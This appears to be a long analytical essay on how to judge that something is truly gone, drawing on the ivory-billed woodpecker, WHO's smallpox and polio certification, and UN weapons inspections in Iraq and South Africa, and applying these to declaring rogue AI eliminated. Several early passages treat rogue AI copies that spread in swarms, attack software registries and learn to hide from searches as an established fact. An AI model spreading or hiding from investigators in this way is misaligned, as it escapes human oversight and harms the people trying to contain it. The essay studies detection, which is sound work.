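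Giving up on a species that is still alive is called the Romeo error, after Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly thinks Juliet is dead, which leads her to kill herself. If officials declare a species extinct, they may end its legal protection and stop paying for searches. Loggers can then clear the forest where the last few animals live, driving the species extinct.

This is partly why the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, asked the Fish and Wildlife Service to reconsider its proposal. It took no position on the recent sightings but wanted surveys to continue. Louisiana's wildlife department supported the declaration because it saw no conclusive evidence of survival and worried about spending scarce money on a bird that was probably gone. The argument is as much about the consequences of being wrong either way as about the evidence. In *When is an “Extinct” Species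 Really Extinct?*, Scott, Ramsey and colleagues complain that criteria for declaring extinction tend to be arbitrary or vague, which leaves plenty of room for such considerations.

Hope may also affect what people report. Steven Latta of the National Aviary in Pittsburgh, who says he has seen an ivory-bill, told the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (*Scientists debate protections over endangered bird*) that the bird "represents hope for endangered species around the world". A security company might be as pleased to find a rogue AI, but few other people would be.

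### Applying the tests to rogue AI

The same basic reasoning applies to rogue AI. A period without sightings is evidence of extinction only if sightings would have continued had the population survived. One certain sighting can also overturn a declaration that rogue AI is gone, as it did for the snail. However, the assumption that sightings occur at a steady rate is much less likely to hold for rogue AI.

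Search effort can change suddenly, as it did when the report on the German wiki prompted volunteers to look for more sites used by OpenAI's agents. When public attention fades, sightings will probably fall even if the number of rogue AIs does not. Clean-ups, regrowth and copies that learn to hide would also change the rate of sightings. Investigators can't separate these effects using only the dates of sightings, so they would also need to record how much people searched and where.

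Delays in recognition cause another problem. A birdwatcher usually knows on the day that he has seen what he thinks is an ivory-bill. By contrast, the attack on RubyGems went four months without being publicly linked to AI. Suppose investigators have ten sightings from the first six months of a ten-month period and none from the last four:

(6/10)^10 ≈ 0.006

The recent lack of reported sightings is weak evidence that the population is gone if people usually take four months to recognise a sighting, because the record would look much the same with the population still active. The observation period should end at the last date for which reports are probably complete, which in this case is six months. The record then no longer ends with a gap in sightings.

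Rogue AI sightings are also unlikely to be independent. Ornithologists can treat several sightings at one place on one day as a single event, and investigators would have to group sightings of a swarm in a similar way. If ten sightings in the first half of a period all came from one swarm, n should arguably be 1 rather than 10, which raises p from 0.001 to 0.5. If investigators counted each of a swarm's thousands of messages as a sighting, almost any silence afterwards would look like conclusive evidence that the rogue AI was gone.

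Investigators would also have to decide which sightings are certain. A seized machine with the model still running would be like a specimen, while a pattern in network traffic would be more like a distant view of a large woodpecker. The bias that Solow and Beet noticed could easily recur. During an outbreak, nobody has much reason to dispute one more suspicious scan, but the first one after a declared clean-up would get intense scrutiny. To reduce this bias, investigators could have every report graded by the same written criteria, and the graders should not know its date.

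A long period without sightings is better evidence of extinction for a bird than for a stored AI model. Ivory-bills probably lived no more than about 15 years, so for the species to survive from 1944 until today, several generations would have had to find mates and raise young without anyone getting a clear photograph. A file of weights on a disconnected drive does not age or need a mate, and it could start a new population the day after investigators used the test to declare the old one extinct.

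## Smallpox and polio: how the WHO certifies eradication

Ornithologists usually have to rely on whatever searching other people happened to do, but the World Health Organization (WHO) can impose requirements before it certifies that a disease is gone. Countries must go without a case for a set number of years and show that they would have noticed one. This worked for smallpox, which nearly always caused a conspicuous rash. Polio is much harder to certify as gone because most infected people never look ill, and the virus has spread unnoticed in places that seemed free of it.

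### Why two years were enough for smallpox

In 1971 a WHO expert committee decided that a country with active surveillance should wait at least two years after its last known case before concluding that smallpox had stopped spreading there. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in the campaign's official history (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), explains why. In countries that searched reasonably well, health workers had found any remaining outbreaks within 12 months of the apparent end of transmission, and the committee doubled that period.

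Fenner and colleagues call the choice of two years arbitrary and say a WHO group adopted it in 1967 without much discussion. They had no obvious reason to play down the rule, since Fenner chaired the commission that certified eradication and his co-author Henderson had run WHO's smallpox unit. Later experience supported the rule. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks after they thought transmission had ended, but never more than 34 weeks later. Once smallpox had gone from India and its neighbours, WHO's staff believed one year would be enough, though they kept to two.

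The rule worked because of how smallpox behaves. The virus had no animal host. Infections without symptoms were rare, and people who had them did not pass the virus on. Nor did the virus lie dormant in people who had recovered. To survive for two years, smallpox therefore needed an unbroken chain of visibly ill people. Each typically infected the next after two to three weeks, so even the thinnest possible chain would contain about 40 cases. If health workers noticed only one case in ten, the chance that they would miss all 40 is:

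0.9^40 ≈ 0.015

This assumes that each case has an independent chance of being found, which is not true if someone is hiding cases. In Indonesia, local officials suppressed reports of smallpox because they feared punishment for failing to control it.

### The search between 1977 and 1980

The last naturally infected smallpox patient developed a rash in Somalia on 26 October 1977. Earlier that month, WHO had brought together 17 experts to decide what evidence countries should provide. Most of them joined the new Global Commission for the Certification of Smallpox Eradication in early 1978.

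The Global Commission wanted the strongest evidence from countries where smallpox was most likely to remain undetected. Between 1973 and 1979, teams of independent experts, called international commissions, assessed 63 countries, mostly ones where smallpox had recently been widespread or could easily return. Another 16, including China and Iran, either received a visit from selected experts or submitted a detailed report. A further 121 countries and territories only had to sign a statement that they had been free of smallpox for at least two years.

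The experts could spare only three or four weeks from their normal jobs, far too little time to search a country themselves, so they tested the country's own search. Each government prepared a file describing how clinics reported disease, where teams had looked for unreported cases, and what had become of suspected cases. After reading it, the experts picked the areas with the weakest records or the highest risk and went there to question health workers and check documents.

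In the searches described in these files, teams usually visited enough communities to cover at least 20–25% of the population. In the last infected countries, they went from house to house several times. Other staff then revisited randomly chosen places to check that the searchers had done their work.

Survey teams also looked for signs of past infections. Variola major, the severe form of smallpox, left facial scars on about 70% of survivors in Asia, so the teams looked for scarred children and asked when they had been ill. A child who had been ill after the country's official last case would have shown that surveillance had missed a case, but teams in 39 countries found no such child. Scars also provided a check on the surveys, because some older children should have had them where smallpox had been common until recently. A team that found none there had probably not looked properly.

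Variola minor, the mild form of smallpox, rarely left scars, so where it had been common, health workers tracked chickenpox instead. People sometimes confused the two diseases, and a system that detected most chickenpox would probably have detected smallpox too. WHO's partner laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested 4,650 specimens in 1978 and 4,280 in 1979, mostly from people with chickenpox, and found no smallpox virus in any of them.

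In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a genuine case of smallpox caught from another person. Reports arrived from many countries, including France and the United States, but they were all false alarms. Surveyors also asked people whether they had heard of the reward and how much it was worth. The amount had risen over the years, so an old figure showed that news of the campaign had not reached that place recently.

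WHO also kept an international register of rumours, because outbreaks had gone unreported before. In 1971 an American epidemiologist spotted smallpox in television footage of a refugee camp in West Bengal. Neither the government nor WHO had known about the outbreak.

The international commissions certified the Horn of Africa, which includes Somalia, on 26 October 1979, exactly two years after the last natural case. In December the Global Commission certified China and Democratic Kampuchea (now Cambodia), the last two countries on its list. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared smallpox eradicated.

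The declaration was correct, although some of the evidence for it was wrong. WHO had believed that China stopped transmission around 1960, but in 1984 it learned of outbreaks there in the mid-1960s. They came from variolation, an old practice of infecting people with material from smallpox sores to protect them. The outbreaks had ended long before 1979.

Rumours of smallpox continued after the declaration. *Post-eradication Operations*, another chapter of the official history, counts 131 that reached WHO's headquarters between 1980 and 1986. Of these, 54 turned out to be chickenpox, 19 measles, 16 skin diseases and 42 mistaken news reports. WHO kept investigating because an unanswered rumour could have led a country to restart vaccination, which occasionally killed people.

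### The Birmingham infection and the remaining virus

Smallpox reappeared during the two-year wait. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with it and died the next month. Her mother caught it from her but recovered. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. The official inquiry, Shooter's *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (1978), concluded that she had caught a laboratory strain, most likely through a service duct.

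According to *Smallpox in Non-endemic Countries*, from the same history, the inquiry also found a probable explanation for a much larger outbreak. In 1966, 72 people in England and Wales caught variola minor, and the earliest known case was a photographer who worked in the same studio as Parker later did. Nobody connected that outbreak with the laboratory for 12 years.

Parker's infection did not restart the two-year waiting period. The Global Commission treated it like a case brought in from abroad, because the outbreak was small and health workers had contained it. This was reasonable because the commission was trying to establish whether smallpox was still spreading naturally. Nobody could have checked every laboratory freezer in the world for the virus. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* explains that WHO's definition of eradication did not require the virus to be extinct.

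The infection did persuade laboratories to give up their stocks. The number of laboratories holding the virus had already fallen from 75 in 1975 to 13 in 1978, and by the end of 1979 it was seven. Since 1984 there have been only two official stores, one in the United States and one in what is now Russia. WHO must inspect both every two years, according to its *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. Its *Biosafety inspection reports* lists the most recent inspections, in Russia in November 2025 and in the United States in April and May 2026.

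Smallpox virus may also exist outside the official stores. In 2014, workers at the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials that seemed to date from the 1950s. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reports that two of them contained live smallpox virus. The vials had been there throughout the campaign and for more than 30 years after the declaration. People could just as easily forget a copy of an AI model's weights on an old drive.

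### Why polio needs a longer wait

Poliovirus multiplies in the gut and spreads mainly through faeces. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and most of the others cause no symptoms at all. A chain of 40 smallpox cases would have been hard to miss, but the chance that a chain of 40 polio infections paralyses nobody is:

(199/200)^40 ≈ 0.82

*Unraveling the Transmission Ecology of Polio* found in simulations that a long period without paralysis cases could mean that the virus was gone or that it was still circulating at a low level. If the virus died out in one place and soon returned from another, the case record could also make it look as if it had never left.

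A long enough period without paralysis is still informative. By the rule of three, there is a 5% chance that 600 infections will cause no paralysis. Spread over three years, 600 infections is about four a week. If doctors detect every case of paralysis, three years without one therefore suggests that the virus is either gone or infecting very few people. A virus that infects very few people is also likely to die out by chance, when none of them passes it on.

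Eichner and Dietz (1996) accounted for both effects with a stochastic model, which simulates an epidemic many times and lets chance decide what happens in each run. They used it to work out how likely the virus was to be still circulating after a given period without a case. *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* summarises the result as 95% confidence that transmission has stopped after three years without a case, assuming perfect surveillance for paralysis.

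The three-year wait rested on more than this model. When an international commission certified the Americas in 1994, after three years without a detected case, it relied on a statistical analysis of the region's surveillance records, with modelling as extra support. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues (2015) reported in *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* that earlier simple models suggested a wait of three to four years, but warned that real populations are more complicated.

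Population size is one complication. A small community has few infections at a time, so it can go longer without a case of paralysis, but the virus is also more likely to run out of people to infect. A 2017 analysis suggested that unusually long silent circulation was fairly likely in populations of 10,000 or fewer. *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson, 2018) rebuilt that model and found a similar trend in the time between detected cases.

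Confidence of 95% in one population also does not give 95% confidence everywhere. If 20 separate populations each had a 95% chance of being free of polio, the chance that all of them were free would be:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

### How WHO measures the search

Doctors do not detect every case of paralysis, so WHO counts paralysis that polio did not cause to find out how many they miss. Other illnesses, such as Guillain–Barré syndrome, also make children's limbs suddenly go limp, a symptom called acute flaccid paralysis. WHO expects a working surveillance system to find at least one of these non-polio cases a year for every 100,000 children under 15.

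A country with five million children should therefore report at least 50 cases a year. If it reports only 20, it is probably missing more than half, and it would presumably miss polio about as often. These cases check a country's reporting in the same way that planted test copies check a search for rogue AI. They are particularly realistic because health workers cannot tell which children have polio until a laboratory examines their stool.

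Countries also aim to collect adequate stool samples from at least 80% of the children. If a country finds 80% of cases and collects adequate samples from 80% of those, it can test for polio in only 64% of paralysed children:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

A good national average can hide areas with no surveillance. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026) covers 24 high-priority countries. In 2025, more than 80% of districts found enough cases of non-polio paralysis in only 16 of those countries. Some districts in Sudan, which was at war, reported no cases.

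Samples also have to reach a laboratory. From 12 October 2025, a border closure prevented Afghanistan from sending its samples to the regional laboratory in Pakistan. By late October, Afghanistan had recorded nine cases of wild polio for the year. The total for 2025 reached 21, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), and some of the 12 additional cases were presumably found in the delayed samples.

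Sewage sampling can detect poliovirus even when nobody is paralysed, because infected people shed it in their faeces. By late October 2025, the Pakistani city of Karachi had reported no paralysis from wild polio that year, but its sewage kept testing positive. Most of the viruses were genetically related, so polio was almost certainly spreading within the city. To check whether a sampling site is suitable, laboratories also look for other common gut viruses. If samples from a site rarely contain any, it may be a poor place to look for polio.

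Genetic sequencing can show how long surveillance has been missing the virus. Poliovirus mutates at a fairly steady rate, so the number of differences between two samples indicates roughly how long ago they had a common ancestor. Specialists call a virus with no close known relative an orphan, because its recent ancestors must have spread undetected. In 2025 nearly a quarter of detections of vaccine-derived polio (a form that develops from the live vaccine) were orphans, with the most in Nigeria and Chad. An exact copy of an AI model's weights has no mutations to count, so investigators would need some other way to tell how long it had been spreading.

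### Silent circulation in Israel and Nigeria

In 2013, routine sampling found wild polio in sewage in southern Israel. The virus kept turning up for about a year but paralysed nobody. Israel had vaccinated nearly all its children with an injected vaccine, which prevents paralysis but does less to stop the virus multiplying in the gut. Healthy children could therefore catch it and pass it on. Without the sewage samples, Israel would have seemed free of polio throughout.

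*Dynamics affecting the risk of silent circulation* (Koopman, Henry and colleagues, 2017) models how poliovirus can spread undetected. In the model, prolonged, low-level circulation can begin once conditions cross a threshold, for example because immunity has been fading for years since people last received the oral vaccine. The paper recommends analysing paralysis reports and sewage results together, because neither is enough on its own to assess the risk that a population has crossed the threshold.

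Nigeria's surveillance failed in a different way. When WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015, the country's last known case of wild polio had been in Kano State in July 2014. In October 2015, *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* estimated a 91% probability that the virus was gone from Kano, which would rise to 99% after another year without a case.

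In the summer of 2016, wild polio paralysed children in Borno, a state in north-east Nigeria. The virus's closest known relative had last appeared in Borno in 2011, so this line had been spreading undetected for about five years. Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group, controlled much of the state, and neither vaccinators nor surveillance staff could reach many residents.

The model may well have been right about Kano. The modelers also sensibly treated 91% as an upper limit for Africa as a whole. But they noted that Nigeria's other states had gone even longer without a case, and in Borno this was partly because so few people could look for cases there.

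*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* later estimated how good Nigeria's surveillance had been. Paralysis reports and sewage sampling together had only a 5–9% chance each month of detecting infection in 2014–16. At 7% a month, and if the months are independent, the chance of two years without a detection while the virus is still there is:

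0.93^24 ≈ 0.18

Someone who began at even odds should therefore still have put the probability of hidden polio at about 15% in the summer of 2016. The chance of missing the virus would have fallen below 5% only after 42 months without a detected case. The true chance was probably higher in Borno, where surveillance was worse than the national average.

Monthly sensitivity rose to 6–12% in 2016–20. WHO certified its African region free of wild polio in August 2020, four years after the last case. At 9% a month, the chance of missing the virus for that long was about 1%:

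0.91^48 ≈ 0.01

### Two types gone and one left

Wild poliovirus has three types, and the polio programme's own Global Commission certifies each separately. It declared type 2 eradicated in September 2015, 16 years after the last known case, according to *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*. Type 3 followed in October 2019. Its last case was in northern Nigeria in 2012, as Healio's *‘A great achievement’* (2019) reports. Both waits were much longer than three years, so it is very unlikely that either type was still circulating.

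Type 2 polio still paralyses children. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Where too few people are immune, this virus can spread from person to person and regain the ability to cause paralysis. In April and May 2016, after type 2 was certified as eradicated, more than 150 countries stopped using the type 2 part of the oral vaccine. Children born afterwards had little gut immunity to type 2, while vaccine-derived strains were still circulating in some places. These strains caused 448 known cases in 2024 and 161 in 2025 by mid-November.

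A declaration that a specific agent is gone can therefore be correct even if a close relative, such as a modified version of an AI model, still causes the same harm.

Wild poliovirus type 1 is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 2026 as the target year for stopping its transmission and 2028 for ending outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2. In November 2025 the Global Commission considered the 2026 target "highly unlikely" and calculated that, even if countries met it, certification could not come before 2029.

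Afghanistan had recorded 42 cases of wild polio in 2026 by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025. Xinhua reports that Afghan health authorities blame the increase on the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. The worldwide total was 48, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026), so the wait for certification has not started.

Regions that already have certificates will have to provide new evidence too. The Global Commission plans to advise them on showing that they are still free of wild poliovirus type 1 (WPV1) and "would have detected WPV1 circulation, had that occurred". They have good reason to keep looking, since wild polio reached Germany in 2025.

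Polio will also leave behind more stocks of virus than smallpox did. WHO's European region alone has 29 laboratories and other sites, in ten countries, that are approved to keep working with poliovirus. Seven other places in the region also hold infectious material. The polio programme's draft strategy for the years after certification, *Sustaining a Polio-free World* (2026), includes an annex on lessons from smallpox.

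### How long other diseases have to be absent

WHO uses similar waiting periods for several other diseases. For malaria and measles, they apply to elimination in a country or region rather than worldwide eradication.

| Disease | Minimum wait | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 2 years | Nearly every infection was visible, and good surveillance found remaining outbreaks within a year |
| Polio | 3 years for the first regional certification | Most infections are invisible, so the virus can spread for a long time without paralysing anyone |
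| Guinea worm | 3 years | The worm takes about a year to emerge from an infected person, so three years covers about three generations |
| Malaria | 3 years | People can carry the parasite without symptoms, and some kinds lie dormant in the liver for months or years |
| Measles | 3 years | Cases are visible, but the virus keeps arriving from abroad, and a country must show that it does not become established again |

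Four such different diseases are unlikely to all need exactly three years, so convention probably played a part. WHO's first definition of smallpox eradication, in 1962, also required three years, and Fenner and colleagues think whoever wrote it probably took the figure from malaria.

The malaria rule of the 1960s also required a country to go three years without any sign of transmission, the last two without general mosquito control. A country that was still spraying might have had no cases only because of the spraying, so the rule tested whether malaria would stay away once spraying stopped. Likewise, if defenders are still shutting down suspicious accounts every day, a quiet period is weaker evidence that rogue AI would stay away after they stop.

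How long investigators should wait depends on how likely a search is to find whatever is left. Suppose they want at most a 5% chance of missing a surviving population, and each month's search is independent of the others.

| Chance of detection each month | Wait needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months |
| 20% | 14 months |
| 7% | 42 months |
| 1% | About 25 years |

Nobody has measured this chance for rogue AI, so there is no good basis yet for choosing two years, three years or any other period.

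## Iraq, South Africa and Syria: certifying that weapons are gone

Local officials sometimes hid cases of smallpox, but hardly any government wanted to keep the disease. Weapons inspectors often deal with a government that may want to keep what it says it has destroyed. In Iraq, inspectors spent years unable to confirm that banned weapons were gone, although nearly all of them were. They could not confirm it in Syria either, where the government was hiding some weapons. In South Africa, they found no sign that the government had held anything back.

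Inspectors have to check that a declaration is both correct and complete. If a government declares 100 bombs in a warehouse, inspectors can go there and count them. Showing that the declaration is complete is much harder, because they have to establish that there are no undeclared bombs anywhere else. This is called the completeness problem.

### What Iraq had to prove

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range of more than 150 km. Iraq had to declare what it held. A new body, UNSCOM, would verify the declaration and supervise the destruction, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would do the same for the nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, said in a January 2003 speech that "declare and verify"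 had too often turned into "hide and seek".

UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) describes how this happened. In 1991 Iraq declared its chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes. It also secretly kept some weapons for about two months. Then, according to Iraqi officials, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran weapons production, ordered them destroyed. His staff did so in the summer of 1991 with no inspectors present, and Iraq said it had destroyed most of the paperwork too. It said the weapons would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong the process", but destroying them in secret greatly prolonged it.

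Iraq also converted its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, into a civilian factory to disguise its purpose. By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of a biological programme. In July Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. Kamel defected to Jordan the next month, and Iraq blamed him for the concealment. It handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

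Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons, according to interview notes that Newsweek reported in 2003. His defection produced evidence both that Iraq had lied about its programmes and that the weapons no longer existed, but the evidence of lying made a much bigger impression.

### The material balance

UNSCOM tried to solve the completeness problem with a material balance:

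remaining = imported + produced − used − destroyed

If inspectors know all four quantities and the result is zero, there is nothing left to find, so they do not have to search the whole country. But Iraq had incomplete records of what it had produced and used, and no independent observer had counted what it destroyed in the summer of 1991. By March 2003, UNMOVIC had a list of about 100 unresolved issues, grouped into 29 clusters. The table gives four of the gaps.

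| Item | Unaccounted for | Where the gap came from |
|---|---|---|
| R-400 bombs, for chemical or biological agents | 300–350 | Iraq raised its production figure from 1,200 to 1,550 and could not document that it had melted down surplus bombs |
| Artillery shells filled with mustard agent | About 550 | Iraq gave several different explanations |
| Other chemical bombs | 6,526 | An air force document showed fewer bombs used against Iran than Iraq had declared |
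| Anthrax | About 10,000 litres | UNMOVIC estimated that Iraq had made more than it declared and had not destroyed it as described |

These gaps are small differences between large numbers, so a modest error in a large number can create one. Iraq declared that it had filled 70,000 artillery shells with chemical agents and fired more than 54,000 of them. Suppose it had miscounted the shells it fired by 1%:

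54,000 × 0.01 = 540

That would account for nearly all of the 550 missing shells. But UNSCOM had good reason to take them seriously, because mustard agent in shells of this kind was still highly pure after 12 years in storage. UNSCOM could not tell from the balance whether Iraq was hiding shells or had kept poor records during a war.

The gap of 6,526 bombs depended on a single document. Iraq said that the officer who compiled it in 1995 had no figures for three airbases, which had lost their records when they were occupied in 1991. If so, missing records accounted for the gap. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation when it wrote its list.

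The method worked better for Iraq's nuclear programme. The IAEA (2003) reported that no nuclear disarmament issues remained unresolved by December 1998, even though Iraq had lied about that programme too.

### How a gap became 10,000 litres of anthrax

The anthrax estimate shows how a gap in records could become a suspected stockpile. Iraq said it had made 8,445 litres by the end of 1990 and then stopped. After filling its bombs and warheads, it had about 3,400 litres left, which it said it destroyed at Al Hakam in July and August 1991.

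UNMOVIC doubted that production had stopped. Iraq had been planning to fit aircraft with spray tanks that would have needed more than 24,000 litres of agent. Inspectors had also found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant, and they trusted a 1990 report that none had been made there that year. A senior scientist said the plant's fermenters had been running in early January 1991.

UNMOVIC then calculated that the fermenters there and at Al Hakam could have made about 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of January. That would have taken 140 kg of yeast extract, and Iraq said 167 kg had been lost or stolen. Other information that UNMOVIC considered credible also pointed to 7,000 undeclared litres. Adding the 3,400 litres Iraq admitted it had left gives roughly 10,000.

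UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had moved its bulk anthrax from Al Hakam before the war. It seemed unlikely that anyone would have brought it back that summer, when staff were removing signs of a weapons programme before inspectors arrived. UNMOVIC therefore thought it highly probable that Iraq had never carried out the destruction it described. It stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had not been destroyed and might still exist.

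Most of this reasoning is sensible, but the last step is weak, because Iraq could have destroyed the anthrax at another place or time and given a false account. UNMOVIC did mention that Iraq might have destroyed it later, but asked Iraq for proof.

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, later reported that Iraqi scientists had deactivated anthrax, dumped it within sight of one of Saddam's palaces, and been too frightened to tell the regime. Nobody had considered this explanation. The inspectors were right to think the official account was false, but that did not mean the anthrax still existed.

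### Nearly a thousand inspections

UNMOVIC inspected sites in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003, just before the US-led invasion. In that time it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

UNMOVIC's inspectors found very little. They discovered 14 empty chemical rocket warheads, and Iraq presented four more. Their main discovery was that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly 183 km, which was over the limit. Iraq had destroyed 50 of these missiles under supervision by the time the inspectors left. *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) concludes that, apart from those missiles, UNMOVIC never found significant quantities of banned items or evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its programmes.

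This did little to reassure anyone who believed Iraq was good at hiding things. Several governments had told UNMOVIC about biological weapons factories mounted on trucks. If inspectors found none, the trucks might have been parked elsewhere or taken apart before the inspections began. Other reports described underground factories, and UNMOVIC noted that inspectors could always have missed a hidden entrance. Inspectors couldn't even assume that an ordinary civilian factory was harmless, because Al Hakam had looked like one for four years.

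How far an unsuccessful search should change someone's mind depends on its assumed sensitivity. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, 90% certainty fell to 47% after a search with a 90% chance of success. Someone who was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, but thought it could hide them from all but 10% of such searches, should still be 89% sure:

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89

Iraq's past deception therefore raised the prior probability that weapons existed and made every search that found nothing weaker evidence that there were none.

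In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that it was reasonable to think Iraq probably had weapons, given its history and Saddam's apparent willingness to suffer sanctions and risk war, but that analysts were far too certain. They tended to attribute the lack of direct evidence to Iraqi concealment instead of asking what they should have seen if Iraq had large, active programmes. Jervis believes better analysis would have made them less confident but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

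That seems right for the autumn of 2002. By March 2003, the inspections should have lowered confidence further, especially where inspectors had visited sites that intelligence agencies suggested. If an agency names a building and inspectors find nothing there, that is evidence that the agency's source is unreliable as well as evidence that the building holds no weapons.

### Who had to prove what

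Resolution 687 put the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq declared that it had done nothing forbidden in the years after 1998, when there were no inspectors in the country. UNMOVIC so had no declared stocks or factories to start from and had to "verify the absence" of banned activity. It considered that Iraq was clearly responsible for providing the evidence.

If a government that has lied repeatedly can't account for its weapons, it is reasonable for inspectors to refuse to certify that it has disarmed. But refusing to certify that weapons are gone is different from finding that they exist. Blix warned the Security Council against concluding that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for". Those who drew that conclusion about Iraq treated its failure to prove it had disarmed as proof that it still had weapons.

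It is also hard to see how Iraq could have passed the test, since any weapon found would have proved a violation and an empty site could mean concealment. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, reported that many of Iraq's new papers only restated earlier declarations. Iraq had started digging up the site where it said it had destroyed its biological bombs, and by 3 March it had recovered eight complete bombs and 94 base plates. But the base plates of biological and chemical R-400 bombs were indistinguishable, so UNMOVIC doubted that the excavation would settle the matter. Even an exact count of the destroyed bombs would not have shown how many Iraq had made.

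Only a full account of production, use and destruction would have been enough, and Iraq probably no longer had the records to provide one. UNMOVIC tried to make the test fairer by ending each cluster in its list with actions that Iraq could take, partly to protect Iraq from demands that kept changing. But the list is dated 6 March 2003, 11 days before inspections stopped.

### What more time would have shown

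On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that the main remaining tasks would take "not … years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq cooperated actively. He wanted better information about where to look more than he wanted extra inspectors. He also hoped to interview people who had taken part in the 1991 destruction, but UNMOVIC had spoken to only a handful of them when it withdrew. Blix later said such interviews might have resolved some issues, though fear of the regime made every interview less credible.

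With more time, inspectors could probably have seriously weakened the case that Iraq had active programmes. In 2010 Blix told the UK's Iraq Inquiry that in a few more months they could have visited all the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested and reported that there were no weapons there. More time would not necessarily have closed the gaps left from 1991, since the list of unaccounted-for items had not shrunk during three and a half months of inspections.

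After the invasion, UNMOVIC (2003) reported that liquid from two of the excavated bombs contained anthrax DNA. This showed that Iraq had buried anthrax bombs where it said it had, but not that it had buried all of them.

The Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam behaved as if he had something to hide, partly because he wanted to be able to restart his programmes once sanctions ended and was reluctant to look weak to Iran.

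Although the statement that Iraq had no stockpile was correct, the country was not completely free of chemical weapons. C. J. Chivers reported in the New York Times in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs over the previous decade, all made before 1991. Many were corroded, and some injured the soldiers who handled them. A few of the gaps in the inspectors' list may have been due to real weapons that Iraq had lost track of.

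### South Africa's uranium records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before IAEA inspections began. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that autumn. The IAEA then had to check whether the list was complete. President F. W. de Klerk did not admit until March 1993 that the weapons had existed.

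Three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, describe the work in *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995). The most important question was whether the country had declared all of its highly enriched uranium, which it had used in its bombs. The uranium came from a pilot plant whose operating records still existed, so inspectors could calculate how much the plant should have produced.

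Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, with less. The process neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so apart from small losses:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails

If inspectors know how much uranium went in and can measure the tails, they can calculate how much uranium-235 must have ended up in the product. They can then compare this with the declared amount.

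The calculation is sensitive to small errors. Suppose a plant has 100 tonnes of tails, and the records give their average uranium-235 content as 0.01 percentage points too low. About 10 kg of uranium-235 then seems to be missing:

100,000 kg × 0.0001 = 10 kg

The IAEA's first calculations for South Africa showed an apparent discrepancy. A similar gap in Iraq might have stayed unresolved for years, but in South Africa inspectors could return to the records, take more measurements and question the people who had run the plant. The inspectors eventually concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

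South Africa also invited inspectors to visit any place at any time, within reason. They went to former weapons facilities, interviewed staff and watched workers disable the shafts at an unused nuclear test site. The government had shredded many documents about weapon design, but this mattered less because the records that showed the total amount of uranium survived.

Even so, the IAEA reported only that it had found no indication that the declaration was incomplete. It did not claim to have proved that nothing was missing. It uses similar wording for other countries today. It had also acknowledged that completeness is inherently hard to verify in a country that has run a large nuclear programme for many years.

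South Africa's motives made this conclusion easier to believe. The government had decided on its own that it no longer needed the weapons, and it wanted to end the country's isolation, so it had more to lose by hiding a bomb than by giving one up.

### Syria before and after Assad

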